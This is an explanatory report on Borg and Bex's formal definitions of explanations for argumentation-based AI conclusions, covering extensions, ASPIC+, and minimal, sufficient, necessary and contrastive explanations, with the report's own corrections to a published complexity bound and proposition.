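# Floris Bex on explaining AI conclusions through formal argumentation

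## Bex's case for argumentation, and how an argumentation system reaches a conclusion

Explainable AI is research on giving people understandable reasons for what an AI system concludes or does. Formal argumentation is a branch of AI that models reasoning as a set of arguments, some of which attack others, and computes which of them a reasoner can accept together. AnneMarie Borg and Floris Bex, computer scientists at Utrecht University, combine these fields by asking what should count as an explanation when an argumentation system accepts or rejects a conclusion. They gave a first formal answer in *A Basic Framework for Explanations in Argumentation* (2021) and a longer one in *Minimality, necessity and sufficiency for argumentation and explanation* (2024).

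Bex came to the subject partly through law. After studying cognitive artificial intelligence at Utrecht, he joined the law faculty at Groningen in 2005 and wrote a doctoral thesis on the logic of reasoning with criminal evidence, according to his inaugural lecture, *AI & Recht* (2026). Since 1 March 2025 he has been Professor of Innovation in AI & Law at Utrecht, dividing his time between the computer science department and the law school. He has given up the chair in Data Science and the Judiciary at Tilburg University that he had held since 2018, according to Utrecht University's *Police and the judiciary should themselves take responsibility*. He also founded the National Police Lab AI, where several universities and the Dutch police develop AI together, and was still its scientific director in 2026, according to Utrecht University's *AI and Law must take each other seriously*. Borg was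 a postdoctoral researcher in the same lab after a doctorate at Ruhr University Bochum, and is now an assistant professor in Utrecht's Responsible AI group, according to Utrecht University's *Dr. A. (Annemarie) Borg*. The Dutch Ministry of Justice and National Police funded the 2021 paper, so the police have a stake in this work as both funder and user.

### Why Bex wants arguments in AI

In his presidential address to the AI and law community, *AI, Law and beyond* (2024), Bex argues that legal decisions must be transparent, contestable and in line with the law, and that purely data-driven AI is not always suited to making them. Data-driven AI learns statistical patterns from large amounts of data, whereas knowledge-based AI reasons from rules that people have written down. In Bex's income tax example, a knowledge-based system applies the rule that anyone with income owes tax on it. A learning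 system may find that the word "self-employed" often appears on returns with a high assessment, and predict a high assessment for the next person who enters it. That prediction may well be right, but it gives the taxpayer no rule to check or dispute.

Generative language models complicate this picture because they produce a justification along with the answer. Bex gives the example of a buyer who has paid an online shop, received nothing, and asks ChatGPT whether to report fraud. The reply reads like legal advice, but Bex argues that the model has only predicted a likely text, which may rest on non-existent case law or on American law. In a position paper, *Transdisciplinary research as a way forward in AI & Law*, he supports his doubts about the legal reasoning of language models with tests from 2023. Models have improved so much since then that those results are weak evidence about current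 ones. Even when a model answers well, though, its written reasons may not be the ones that produced the answer. An argumentation system computes its conclusion from its arguments, so the reasons it gives are the ones that produced the conclusion.

The expert systems of the 1980s, which were supposed to imitate doctors and lawyers by applying pre-programmed rules, also failed. They disappointed their investors when it turned out that doctors and lawyers do more than apply rules. Researchers in AI and law then developed argumentation logics, in which rules can have exceptions and arguments compete. For example, a witness statement may support the conclusion that a suspect was at the scene, while the possibility that the witness is mistaken is a counterargument. Classical logic does not allow for such inconsistency, but an argumentation logic takes it into account when working out the conclusion.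 Bex likens this to the way a lawyer weighs the arguments in a concrete case.

Bex acknowledges that entering all the relevant expert knowledge into a system is slow and difficult, and that rule-based systems work poorly on noisy text and on legal concepts without fixed boundaries. Peter van Koppen, a legal psychologist who co-supervised Bex's thesis, called the argumentation researchers "schema builders", people who drew simplified diagrams of how humans really reason with evidence. Bex therefore argues for rules only in bounded domains, where the law is relatively simple, static and known, and recommends hybrid systems in which a learning component extracts facts from text and a knowledge-based component reasons with them.

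Bex seems to go too far when he writes that only a knowledge-based system with explicit legal rules can explain its recommendations to citizens in the way he has in mind. The same paper describes neural networks trained to solve argumentation problems, and says they can output the reasoning behind a conclusion as well as the conclusion. Explicit rules may be the most dependable source of legal reasons, but not the only possible one.

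Explicit rules alone do not make a system understandable either. In the presidential address, Bex disputes the common assumption that knowledge-based methods are "inherently explainable". A complex rule-based system allows many different explanations of the same conclusion, and a designer has to decide which to show. The definitions by Borg and Bex are meant to address this problem.

### Explaining is not the same as arguing

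When an explanation is made of arguments, it is easy to confuse explaining with arguing. Bex had already examined this confusion with the argumentation theorist Douglas Walton in *Combining Explanation and Argumentation in Dialogue* (Bex and Walton, 2011). They write that people argue to convince someone of a claim that is in doubt, and explain to help someone understand a claim that is not. Someone who says that the Challenger spacecraft exploded because an O-ring failed is explaining, since nobody doubts the explosion. Bex and Walton use the dialogue to tell the two apart, because arguments can be causal and explanations can run from evidence to conclusion, so the logical form of the reasoning does not distinguish them. In their dialogue system, a participant may argue only for a claim to which the other party is not yet committed, and may request an explanation only of a claim that both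 parties already hold.

The difference matters because arguments and explanations are judged by different standards. Suppose a bank customer offers a friend as a reference, then vouches for the friend himself. This argument is worthless because each man's credibility depends on the other's. A circular explanation, however, can be good. For example, a diabetic's weight gain raises insulin, which increases appetite, which leads to more weight gain. An explanation of this process has to include the whole cycle.

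By this test, the question "why is argument A accepted?" is a request for an explanation. Borg and Bex assume that the system accepts A and look for the reasons. A citizen who reads on a police website that a complaint is probably not a case of fraud may instead want to be convinced. The same arguments can serve both purposes, but someone can understand how a system reached a verdict and still think the verdict is wrong.

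### Three links between argumentation and explainable AI

Borg and Bex distinguish three connections between the fields. First, argument and explanation are conceptually linked as different forms of reasoning, which is the subject of Bex's paper with Walton. Second, researchers use formal argumentation to explain the output of other, less interpretable AI models. Third, argumentation systems are themselves in practical use and their conclusions need explaining, which is the purpose of Borg and Bex's framework.

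*Argumentative XAI* (Čyras, Rago and colleagues, 2021) surveys the large literature on using arguments to explain other models. It separates systems built to reason with arguments from those onto which researchers later map arguments, and it classes each such mapping as complete or approximate. Researchers have completely mapped PageRank, which scores web pages by the links between them. Each page and each link becomes an argument, with positive and negative effects on the scores. The mapping the survey describes for Bayesian networks, which represent probabilities and the dependencies between them, is only approximate. An approximate mapping may produce a clear explanation that does not match what the model did.

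Borg and Bex avoid that risk because the arguments they select come from the structure that determined the conclusion. Their approach has a narrower scope, however, because their definitions apply only once somebody has represented a problem as arguments and attacks. The definitions do not by themselves explain how a neural network reaches its output.

### Six arguments and their extensions

They start from the abstract argumentation framework, which Phan Minh Dung introduced in 1995. It consists of a set of arguments, *Args*, and an attack relation, *Att*, which is a set of ordered pairs where (B, A) means that B attacks A. One can draw the framework as a graph with arguments as nodes and attacks as arrows. It represents only which arguments attack which, and leaves out their content.

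Borg and Bex use an example with six arguments, A to F. B attacks A. C and E each attack B. C and D attack each other, and so do E and F. In symbols:

*Args* = {A, B, C, D, E, F}

*Att* = {(B, A), (C, B), (E, B), (C, D), (D, C), (E, F), (F, E)}

A reasoner cannot accept all six at once. An extension is a set of arguments that can be accepted together under a chosen rule, called a semantics. The usual semantics build on a few definitions. A set is conflict-free if no member attacks another. It defends an argument if it attacks every attacker of that argument. A conflict-free set that defends all its members is admissible, and an admissible set that contains every argument it defends is complete. The grounded extension is the smallest complete set. A preferred extension is a complete set not contained in any larger one.

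The grounded extension is the most cautious answer, and in this example it is empty. To find it, one starts with the arguments that nothing attacks, adds whatever those arguments defend, and repeats until there is nothing new to add. Here there is no argument to start from, because every argument has an attacker: B attacks A, C and E attack B, C and D attack each other, and E and F attack each other. The empty set defends nothing, so it already contains everything it defends, and no complete set can be smaller.

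Preferred semantics lets a reasoner choose between arguments that attack each other. C and D attack each other and have no other attackers, so each can defend itself. The same is true of E and F. A largest possible set therefore contains one argument from each pair, which gives four combinations. If the set contains C or E, it attacks B and so defends A, which means the set includes A. If it contains D and F, it attacks both of B's attackers, so it includes B and excludes A, which B attacks.

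| Preferred extension | Choice between C and D | Choice between E and F | Members that attack B |
|---|---|---|---|
| {A, C, E} | C | E | C and E |
| {A, C, F} | C | F | C |
| {A, D, E} | D | E | E |
| {B, D, F} | D | F | none |

Other complete sets lie between the empty set and these four. In each, the reasoner decides one conflict and leaves the other open. One example is {A, C}, which includes A because C attacks B, and leaves out both E and F. The four preferred extensions are also stable, meaning each attacks every argument it leaves out.

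When there are several extensions, a system needs a further rule to decide whether to accept a single argument. Skeptical acceptance requires the argument to belong to every extension, while credulous acceptance requires it to belong to at least one. Under preferred semantics, all six arguments in the example are credulously accepted. A appears in three extensions, B in one, and C, D, E and F in two each. None is skeptically accepted, since even A is missing from {B, D, F}. Grounded semantics yields only one extension, so both rules give the same result. In the example that extension is empty, so the system accepts none of the arguments.

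The same arguments and attacks can thus lead one system to accept A and another to reject it. The question "Why is A accepted?" has a definite answer only if the semantics and the acceptance test are known, so Borg and Bex include both in their definitions of an explanation.

### Building the same arguments from premises and rules

In an application, arguments have content that determines which ones attack each other. Borg and Bex use ASPIC+, a formal system that builds arguments from a knowledge base and a set of rules. Its premises are either axioms, which cannot be attacked, or ordinary premises, which can. Its rules are either strict, meaning the conclusion always follows, or defeasible, meaning it follows unless there is an exception. One argument can attack another in three ways: by contradicting an ordinary premise (undermining), by contradicting the conclusion of a defeasible rule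 (rebutting), or by denying that a defeasible rule applies in the case (undercutting).

The six arguments reappear in this setting with an internal structure. There are five ordinary premises, *r*, *s*, *t*, *v* and *w*, and six defeasible rules:

- A infers *u* from *w*.
- C infers *q* from *r* and *s*, while D infers not-*q* from *v*.
- E infers not-*p* from *r* and *t*, while F infers *p* from *v*.
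- B combines D and F and concludes that the rule used in A does not apply.

C and D rebut each other, as do E and F, and B undercuts A. C and E also attack B, because B is built on D and F, and an attack on either of those is an attack on B as well. The abstract graph did not include this reason.

Giving arguments an internal structure changes two things. First, each premise also counts as an argument. Nothing in the example attacks the five premises, so the grounded extension is no longer empty. It contains the premises, but still none of the arguments A to F. Second, one can ask whether a conclusion is accepted, rather than an argument. A conclusion can be skeptically accepted even when no single argument for it is, as long as every extension contains some argument for it.

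### What membership in an extension leaves out

An argumentation system that is asked why it accepts an argument A can always give a correct answer, for example that A belongs to three of the four preferred extensions. Borg and Bex object that this answer only applies the definitions of "extension" and "credulously accepted" to the case. It does not identify the arguments that influenced the outcome.

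Printing the whole extension would not help much either. In {A, C, F}, any explanation of why A is accepted must include C, because C attacks B, the only direct attacker of A. F counts against A, because it attacks E, A's other possible defender. A reader given only these three letters could not tell which argument helps A and which counts against it. Suppose we add a seventh argument, G, that attacks nothing and that nothing attacks. G would be in every preferred extension, three of which also contain A, but removing it would not change whether A is accepted. In a system with hundreds of arguments, an extension could consist largely of arguments like G. Xiuyi Fan and Francesca Toni raised this objection before Borg and Bex, who conclude from it that an explanation of A must contain only arguments that can affect whether A is accepted.

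## How the basic framework builds an explanation

*Good Explanations for Formal Argumentation* (Borg and Bex, 2020) applies a distinction from explainable AI between global and local explanations. The extensions of an argumentation framework are a global explanation, because they show everything one can conclude from the model. Lay users generally need a local explanation, which gives the reasons for a single conclusion. To build one, Borg and Bex first identify which arguments are relevant to the argument being explained, and then use an extension to select among them.

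### Relevant arguments

An argument directly defends another if it attacks one of that argument's attackers. Borg and Bex extend attack and defence to chains of attacks, so that the first argument in a chain attacks the last if the number of attacks is odd and defends it if the number is even. In the six-argument example, C attacks B and B attacks A, so C defends A. D attacks C, so D indirectly attacks A through a chain of three attacks. Applying the rule to the whole graph gives A two defenders, C and E, and three attackers, B, D and F.

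An argument is relevant to another if it directly or indirectly attacks or defends that argument and does not attack itself. All five other arguments are therefore relevant to A. D and F are not relevant to each other, because no chain of attacks connects them. The definition also excludes isolated arguments like G.

Relevance depends on the graph and not on the semantics, so it shows only that one argument could influence another. Suppose A attacks B, B attacks C and C attacks A. If a chain of attacks can go round this cycle repeatedly, each of the three arguments, including A itself, has an even chain to A. All three therefore defend A, but no complete extension contains A, so Borg and Bex tie each explanation to an extension.

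### Why an argument is in or out

Two sets do most of the work. The symbol ℰ stands for an extension, to keep it apart from the argument E:

- Defending(A, ℰ) contains the members of ℰ that defend A, directly or indirectly.
- NoDefAgainst(A, ℰ) contains the arguments that attack A, directly or indirectly, and that no member of ℰ attacks.

The explanation for credulous acceptance of an argument A is Defending(A, ℰ) for one chosen extension ℰ that contains A. Skeptical acceptance depends on every extension, so its explanation has to give a Defending set for each. If at least one extension lacks A, a skeptical reasoner cannot accept it, and the explanation is NoDefAgainst(A, ℰ) for one such extension. If no extension contains A, even a credulous reasoner cannot accept it, and the explanation has to give a NoDefAgainst set for every extension.

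In the six-argument example under preferred semantics, the explanation for accepting A is {C, E} in the extension {A, C, E}, {C} in {A, C, F}, and {E} in {A, D, E}. F is left out of the second explanation because it attacks A. The explanation for why A is not skeptically accepted is the whole of the remaining extension, {B, D, F}, because none of its members attacks B, D or F. B attacks A directly, while D and F protect B by attacking C and E.

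Grounded semantics also gives {B, D, F} as the explanation for not accepting A. In the preferred extension, the reasoner accepts all three attackers. But the grounded extension is empty, so the reasoner accepts none of them and only lacks a defence against them. A system that printed only the set would not show whether A was defeated or undecided.

The sets that explain why A is in an extension also explain why B is out of it. In {A, C, F}, for example, C is both A's defender and the attacker that B has no defence against. Borg and Bex prove more generally that when an extension contains A, every argument that defends A there also appears in the explanation of why at least one of A's direct attackers is out.

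None of the six arguments is skeptically accepted, so Borg and Bex use a second example to show a skeptical explanation. B attacks A. C and D each attack B, and D and E attack each other. The preferred extensions are {A, C, D} and {A, C, E}. Both contain A, and its skeptical explanation consists of two sets, {C, D} and {C}.

A weakness of the basic definition is that an explanation includes every defender in the extension, even those the conclusion does not depend on. In this example, D appears in one of the two sets, but removing it would not change the status of A, because nothing attacks C and C defeats B with or without D. D could matter only if C were absent. Borg and Bex deal with this separately, through minimality, necessity and sufficiency.

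### When an explanation is empty

Borg and Bex prove that an acceptance explanation is empty exactly when nothing attacks the argument. If B attacks A and an extension contains A, the extension must also contain an argument that attacks B, and that argument defends A. An unattacked argument needs no defender. Borg and Bex recommend that an application show a separate message in this case, for example that there are no conflicts.

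A non-acceptance explanation, by contrast, is never empty under the basic definition. A complete extension contains every argument it defends, so if it omits A, it leaves at least one of A's attackers unattacked, and that attacker goes into the explanation. This holds for complete, grounded and preferred semantics, but not for admissible sets, which may omit arguments they defend. For example, with two unconnected arguments, A and B, the set {B} is admissible but omits A, even though nothing attacks A. Borg and Bex give a separate definition for such cases.

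The definition of relevance fits poorly with this result. Suppose B attacks both itself and A, and there are no other attacks. No complete extension contains A, and NoDefAgainst gives {B} as the reason. But B attacks itself, so by definition it is not relevant to A. Leaving B out would empty the explanation, even though only B keeps A from being accepted. It seems better here to keep the explanation and relax the definition of relevance.

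### What changed between 2021 and 2024

The 2024 definitions differ from those in *A Basic Framework for Explanations in Argumentation*, where the skeptical acceptance explanation was a single set that merged the defenders from all extensions. Borg and Bex (2020) give the same definition in *Necessary and Sufficient Explanations in Abstract Argumentation*. In the example with C, D and E, this definition produces {C, D}, which does not show that one extension defends A without D.

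Merging can hide a detail or, worse, combine arguments that no reasoner could accept together. If C is removed from the same example and E attacks B as well, the preferred extensions are {A, D} and {A, E}, so A is still skeptically accepted. The merged explanation is {D, E}, but D and E attack each other. The 2024 version gives {D} and {E} as separate sets, which correctly shows that A has a defender whether one accepts D or E.

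Non-acceptance explanations were also merged sets until 2024, when they became separate. The other change is that the notation now includes the extension when an explanation needs only one, so a user can ask about a particular scenario. Previously, a credulous acceptance explanation could come from any extension containing the argument, with no indication of which. For A in the six-argument example, a system could have returned {C, E}, {C} or {E}. An application can still choose an extension at random, but the explanation then records the choice.

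### Choosing the reasons and how to show them

Borg and Bex call the framework flexible because a designer can adjust two of its functions. The first, 𝔻, determines which arguments count as reasons. In the basic version it returns Defending for acceptance and NoDefAgainst for non-acceptance. A designer can instead restrict it to direct defenders and direct attackers, which may suit a system with long chains of attacks. The second, 𝔽, determines whether the user sees the whole of each chosen argument, only its premises, or only the rules used to build it.

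The table shows the results of applying both functions to A under preferred semantics. Its last column uses the ASPIC+ version of the example, where C has the premises *r* and *s*, E has *r* and *t*, and B, D and F all have *v*.

| Extension | Is A in it? | All reasons | Direct reasons only | Premises of all reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A, C, E} | yes | C, E | C, E | *r*, *s*, *t* |
| {A, C, F} | yes | C | C | *r*, *s* |
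| {A, D, E} | yes | E | E | *r*, *t* |
| {B, D, F} | no | B, D, F | B | *v* |

Restricting the reasons to direct ones changes only the last row, because C and E are already direct defenders. The answer "B attacks A and nothing in this extension attacks B" is short, but it does not explain why B survives the attacks from C and E. Showing premises is another way to shorten the explanation. The three attackers all depend on *v*, so a user who knows that *v* is false knows what to dispute. But a list of premises does not show how *v* leads to an objection against A.

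One variant of 𝔻 lists only the undefended attackers that A does not itself attack, directly or indirectly. If A and B attack each other and the extension is {B}, this variant returns nothing, because A attacks B. The guarantee of a non-empty explanation holds for the basic function and for the version restricted to direct attackers, but not for every choice of 𝔻.

### Explaining a formula

People who use a legal or police system are more likely to ask about a conclusion than about an argument. In ASPIC+, a conclusion is a formula, and several arguments may support it. An explanation of a formula must therefore give an argument for it and the reasons that argument is accepted. Borg and Bex represent this as a pair consisting of an argument for the formula and the set that 𝔻 returns for that argument.

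In one of their examples, *t* is an axiom and *r* is an ordinary premise. These give rise to seven arguments:

- A₁ is *t* itself. A₂ infers not-*r* from it, A₃ infers *q* from *t* and not-*r*, and A₄ infers *p* from *q*.
- B₁ is *r* itself. B₂ infers *p* from it, and B₃ infers not-*q* from it.

The preferred extensions are {A₁, A₂, A₃, A₄} and {A₁, B₁, B₂, B₃}. The arguments for *p*, A₄ and B₂, each appear in only one extension, so neither is skeptically accepted. The formula *p* is skeptically accepted, because each extension contains an argument for it. Its explanation pairs A₄ with its defenders A₂ and A₃, and B₂ with its defender B₁. Explaining only one of these arguments could not show why a cautious reasoner may conclude *p*.

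A simpler type of explanation for a formula lists only the accepted arguments that support it. For *p* these are A₄ and B₂. Borg and Bex call this an existence explanation because it shows why one can derive the formula, without considering how its arguments survive attack.

For a formula that is not accepted, the pair contains an argument for it and the attackers against which that argument has no defence. In the second extension, *q* is not accepted because A₃ has no defence against B₁ and B₃. When no argument for the formula exists, the 2021 framework instead gives an explanation that lists the rules that could have produced the formula, their conditions, and the facts missing from the knowledge base. This explanation may well be more useful than the pair to someone whose application has failed because a document is missing. The 2024 paper mentions its definition but does not repeat it.

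### Fan and Toni's explanations as a special case

Fan and Toni defined explanations through defence before Borg and Bex did. Their 2015 paper, *On Computing Explanations in Argumentation*, introduced a semantics for this purpose called related admissibility. A set is related admissible if it is admissible and all its members defend one particular member, the topic. Such a set is an explanation of its topic.

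The example is a choice of accommodation in London. The argument for a student residence faces two objections, that one could stay at the John Howard Hotel or at the Ritz instead. The John Howard is not quiet, the Ritz has no rooms left, and neither is cheap. The point about price answers both objections, so it and the choice of the residence form an explanation. The points about noise and the lack of rooms answer one objection each, so together with the choice they form another. London also has good public transport, but this answers neither objection, so it is not part of any explanation.

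Borg and Bex report that these explanations correspond to their own credulous acceptance explanations when one uses admissible sets as the semantics and all defenders as the reasons. One can see why by taking any admissible set that contains A and keeping only A and the members that defend it. If something attacks one of the remaining defenders, the original set contains an argument that attacks the attacker. That argument also defends A, so it is kept too. The smaller set is therefore still admissible, and all its members defend A.

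The two definitions differ slightly. In Fan and Toni's version, every argument defends itself, so an explanation always contains the argument it explains. An unattacked argument is therefore explained by itself, whereas in Borg and Bex's version its explanation is the empty set. Borg and Bex's framework is more general because it works with several existing semantics and also explains why an argument is not accepted.

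### Computing an explanation

Borg and Bex find the relevant arguments by tracing attacks backwards from A. Their algorithm goes to A's attackers, then to their attackers, and so on, recording the distance from A at each step. An argument at an odd distance attacks A, and one at an even distance defends it. A path can revisit an argument but cannot reuse an attack, so the search ends even if the graph has cycles.

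Borg and Bex state that the algorithm runs in polynomial time, of order |*Args*| · |*Att*|², where |*Args*| is the number of arguments and |*Att*| is the number of attacks. They reason that, for each starting argument, the algorithm considers each attack at most |*Att*| times. The bound assumes that the extensions are already known.

This report's own check of the printed procedure, which is not a published result, contradicts this bound. The procedure records the attacks it has visited, but after each branch it resets that record to what it was before the branch, so it explores the same part of the graph again whenever it arrives there by another route. Consider a "diamond", in which one argument attacks two others and both of those attack a fourth. Joining *k* diamonds end to end gives 3*k* + 1 arguments and 4*k* attacks. Going backwards from the last argument, the procedure has two routes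 through each diamond, so it follows 2ᵏ paths to the first argument. With 20 diamonds, there are 61 arguments and 80 attacks but 1,048,576 paths. The procedure considers each of the two farthest attacks 524,288 times, although the stated limit is 80. All these paths have the same length, so the extra work adds nothing to the result.

Deleting the reset could make the procedure miss that an argument both attacks and defends A. A better repair is to search over pairs of an argument and a parity, odd or even. Each step back along an attack switches the parity, and the search expands each pair at most once. There are at most 2|*Args*| pairs for each starting argument, so the total time is of order |*Args*| · (|*Args*| + |*Att*|). The search does not record exact distances, but the basic explanations need only the parity, and direct attackers and defenders can be read from the attack relation.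 Borg and Bex are therefore right that the basic explanation for a given extension can be computed in polynomial time, although their printed procedure does not achieve this.

The search by parity also follows the definitions more closely than the printed procedure does. In the circle of three arguments, C attacks A directly and also defends A through a chain of four attacks, which uses the attack from C to A twice. The printed procedure doesn't allow an attack to be used twice, so it records C only as an attacker.

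A second discrepancy affects non-acceptance. By definition, NoDefAgainst leaves out an attacker only if the extension attacks it directly. The formula given for use with the algorithm also leaves out attackers that the extension attacks indirectly. Suppose that X attacks Y and Z, Y attacks Z, Z attacks B, and B attacks A. The grounded extension is {X, B}, and under the definition, B and X explain why A is not accepted. But X attacks B indirectly, through Y and Z, so the formula leaves out B, the only direct attacker of A. An implementer should test for direct attacks, as the definition requires.

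The assumption that the extensions are known matters most for skeptical explanations. In the example where C and D defend A, and D and E attack each other, suppose there are *k* pairs like D and E instead of one. Each pair doubles the number of preferred extensions, and each extension has a different set of defenders of A. The skeptical explanation then consists of 2ᵏ sets, so writing it down takes time exponential in *k*. The merged set of 2021 would contain only *k* + 1 arguments. Separating the sets made the explanation more accurate, but in the worst case it is too long to read.

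## Choosing a short explanation: minimal, necessary, sufficient and contrastive reasons

A basic explanation contains every defender of an argument in an extension, but people explaining something to each other do not usually list every cause. Borg and Bex take this point from Tim Miller's survey of social science research in their 2020 paper on necessity and sufficiency. They report that people select one explanation from a possibly infinite number, using criteria such as simplicity, necessity and sufficiency. Borg and Bex define these criteria formally, and they interpret simplicity as minimality, which means having few arguments. This choice is debatable, since one argument with ten premises may be harder to follow than three arguments with one premise each.

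### Minimal explanations

Borg and Bex call a basic explanation size-minimal if no other has fewer arguments, and subset-minimal if no other consists of only some of its arguments. In the six-argument example under preferred semantics, the basic explanations for accepting A are {C, E}, {C} and {E}. Only {C} and {E} are minimal, and they are minimal in both senses.

The tests can also give different results. In 2020, Borg and Bex used a version of the example with a seventh argument, G. In this version, F attacks E but E does not attack F, and G and F attack each other, so E can be defended against F only with G. The basic explanations for A become {C, E, G}, {C} and {E, G}. Both {C} and {E, G} are subset-minimal, but only {C} is size-minimal. A system that minimises size would never show the user that A has a second, independent defence.

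Minimality only chooses among the basic explanations, so it doesn't help when there is just one. Borg and Bex show this with a framework of eight arguments, A to H, whose only preferred extension is {A, C, E, F, H}. The only basic explanation for A is {C, E, F, H}, so it is minimal by default. Yet either pair, C and E or F and H, can defend A without the other.

### Sufficient and necessary arguments

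A set of arguments is sufficient for the acceptance of A if it settles the matter without help from any others. Borg and Bex require three things of such a set S:

- Every member of S is relevant to A.
- No member of S attacks another.
- S attacks every argument that attacks A or a member of S.

An argument is necessary for accepting A if it is relevant to A and belongs to every admissible set that contains A. Borg and Bex also include A itself in its sufficient sets and count it as necessary for its own acceptance. Leaving A out, as this section does, makes the results easier to compare with the basic explanations.

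In the six-argument example, {C} is sufficient for A because C attacks both B, the only attacker of A, and D, the only attacker of C. {E} is also sufficient for A, because E attacks B and F. Neither C nor E is necessary, since {A, C} and {A, E} are both admissible. B has two attackers, C and E. Only D attacks C and only F attacks E, so {D, F} is sufficient for B, and both D and F are necessary.

In the eight-argument example, the smallest sufficient sets for A are {C, E} and {F, H}, each half the size of the only basic explanation. Borg and Bex prove that for every basic acceptance explanation there is a minimal sufficient set that is no larger.

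Sufficient sets that are not minimal can mislead. The definition requires members to be relevant, and attackers of A are relevant too. So {C, F} counts as sufficient for A, even though F attacks E and so works against A. Borg and Bex leave this set out of their list for the example but mention it later. A reader who saw it would naturally take F as a reason for A, so an application should show only minimal sets.

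Sufficiency does not depend on the semantics or the extension, which creates a further risk. In the earlier example, B attacks A, C and D both attack B, and D and E attack each other. {D} is sufficient for A, because D attacks both B and E. But the grounded extension is {A, C}, which leaves the conflict between D and E unresolved. A system using grounded semantics could therefore explain why it accepts A by citing D, which it does not accept. Borg and Bex rightly refuse to cut sufficient sets down to the members that are in the extension, since this can leave meaningless fragments. A designer could instead show only the sufficient sets wholly inside the extension, which here leaves {C}.

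### A premise can be necessary when no argument is

In the ASPIC+ version of the six-argument example, neither of the defenders C and E is necessary for A, but the premise *r*, on which both depend, is necessary. Without *r*, C and E disappear, nothing attacks B any longer, and B defeats A.

To find such premises, Borg and Bex first list the premises of each sufficient set and then keep those that all the sets share. Including A's own premise *w*, the minimal sufficient sets have the premises {*r*, *s*, *w*} and {*r*, *t*, *w*}, which share *r* and *w*. The order matters because finding the necessary arguments first and then listing their premises would yield only *w*.

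The same reasoning applies to how a conclusion is derived. Suppose one argument infers *u* from *r* and *s*, and another infers it from *s* and *t*. Either argument is enough to derive *u*, but *u* cannot be derived without *s*. A shared premise is probably the most useful thing to know for someone who wants to check or contest a decision, because the whole decision depends on that one fact.

### Reasons for non-acceptance

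Any set of relevant arguments that includes a direct attacker of A is sufficient for the non-acceptance of A. An indirect attacker can also be sufficient. If D attacks C, C attacks B, B attacks A and there are no other attacks, accepting D rules out C, so B is accepted and defeats A. In the six-argument example, however, E also attacks B. Borg and Bex call D's attack on A "contested" in such a case, and D is then sufficient only together with F, which rules out E. The minimal sufficient sets are therefore {B} and {D, F}.

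Borg and Bex test whether an argument is necessary for the non-acceptance of A by deleting it from the framework and checking whether A becomes accepted. Under preferred semantics with skeptical acceptance, B, D and F all pass this test. Without B, nothing attacks A. Without D, nothing attacks C, so C is in every extension and always defends A. Deleting F has the same effect through E.

The results for A and B under preferred semantics are as follows, with subset-minimal sufficient sets.

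| Question | Basic explanations | Minimal sufficient sets | Necessary arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why is A credulously accepted? | {C, E}, {C}, {E} | {C}, {E} | none |
| Why is B credulously accepted? | {D, F} | {D, F} | D, F |
| Why is A not skeptically accepted? | {B, D, F} | {B}, {D, F} | B, D, F |
| Why is B not skeptically accepted? | {C, E}, {C}, {E} | {C}, {E} | none |

In the row on A's non-acceptance, D is necessary even though {B} is sufficient without it, because the two definitions use different tests. Sufficiency concerns what follows if a reasoner accepts B, which no reasoner can do without D and F to protect it. Necessity concerns what happens when D is missing from the framework. The explanation {B} therefore leaves out the arguments that protect B. It fits grounded semantics even less well, because accepting B would rule out A, but a grounded reasoner accepts neither.

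### Do all basic explanations share only necessary arguments?

Borg and Bex state in their Proposition 8 that the arguments necessary for accepting A are exactly those that appear in all of A's basic explanations. They assert this for admissible, complete, grounded, preferred and stable semantics. Their 2020 paper already contains the claim, with the same proof.

The claim holds only for admissible semantics, according to an unpublished check made for this reference. The counterexample is the framework with C, D and E from the 2024 paper. Under preferred semantics, its basic explanations for A are {C, D} and {C}, which both contain C. But Borg and Bex correctly say that C is not necessary, because D is already sufficient. The set {A, D} is admissible and does not contain C.

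| Semantics | Basic explanations for A | Shared by all |
|---|---|---|
| Admissible | {C}, {D}, {C, D} | none |
| Complete | {C}, {C, D} | C |
| Grounded | {C} | C |
| Preferred | {C}, {C, D} | C |
| Stable | {C}, {C, D} | C |

The eight-argument example also contradicts the proposition. It has only one preferred extension, so all four defenders are trivially shared, but Borg and Bex report that no argument other than A is necessary.

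If an argument is not necessary, the definition guarantees an admissible set that contains A and lacks that argument. In their proof, Borg and Bex mistakenly treat this set as an extension under whichever semantics they have chosen. The set {A, D} is not a preferred extension, or even a complete one, because nothing attacks C and a complete extension must include every unattacked argument.

Half of the proposition still holds. Every necessary argument appears in every basic explanation, because complete, grounded, preferred and stable extensions are all admissible. The converse holds under admissible semantics because, as in the comparison with Fan and Toni, an admissible set containing A stays admissible when reduced to A and its defenders. An argument found in every admissible set containing A must therefore be a defender of A.

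Borg and Bex use the mistaken proposition to conclude that a system can compute necessary arguments from the basic explanations. Under preferred semantics, such a system would wrongly present C as necessary. It should instead take the arguments common to all sufficient sets. Borg and Bex correctly identify these as the necessary arguments in a separate result.

If C is deleted, the preferred extensions become {A, D} and {B, E}, and A is no longer skeptically accepted. C is therefore needed for the skeptical acceptance of A but not for its credulous acceptance, a distinction the definition of necessity does not make. Treating the arguments shared by all extensions as the necessary ones does not solve the problem. If E is deleted instead, C and D are both in every extension, although either could defend A alone. The deletion test that Borg and Bex use for non-acceptance would give a better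 answer for skeptical acceptance in both cases, since it would count C as necessary in the original framework and neither C nor D as necessary once E is deleted.

### Why this conclusion and not that one?

People who ask "why P?" often mean "why P rather than Q?". P is called the fact and Q the foil. Borg and Bex (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Argumentation-Based Conclusions*, apply this idea to arguments. They look for reasons that count both for the fact and against the foil. If Acc(A) is the basic explanation for accepting A and NotAcc(B) the basic explanation for not accepting B, the answer to "why A and not B?" is:

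- Acc(A) ∩ NotAcc(B), the arguments that the two explanations share, if there are any;
- the pair ⟨Acc(A), NotAcc(B)⟩ if they share none.

If there are several foils, their non-acceptance explanations are first merged into one set. A matching definition covers the reverse question of why the fact is not accepted while the foil is. Either question makes sense only if no extension contains both the fact and the foil, and if one of them attacks the other, directly or indirectly.

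In the six-argument example, A and B meet these conditions under preferred semantics. This preprint still uses merged sets for non-acceptance, so NotAcc(B) is {C, E}, which contains every basic explanation for A. The contrastive explanation is therefore {C, E}, {C} or {E}, no shorter than the basic one. This is because B is the only direct attacker of A, so every defence of A is also an attack on B.

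Contrast does help with a question about B. The basic explanation for B is {D, F}. For "why B and not C?", NotAcc(C) is {D}, so the answer is D alone. For "why B and not E?", the answer is F alone. Each answer is shorter than any sufficient set for B and omits an argument that is necessary for B. A contrastive explanation addresses the user's question but may leave out much of what the conclusion depends on.

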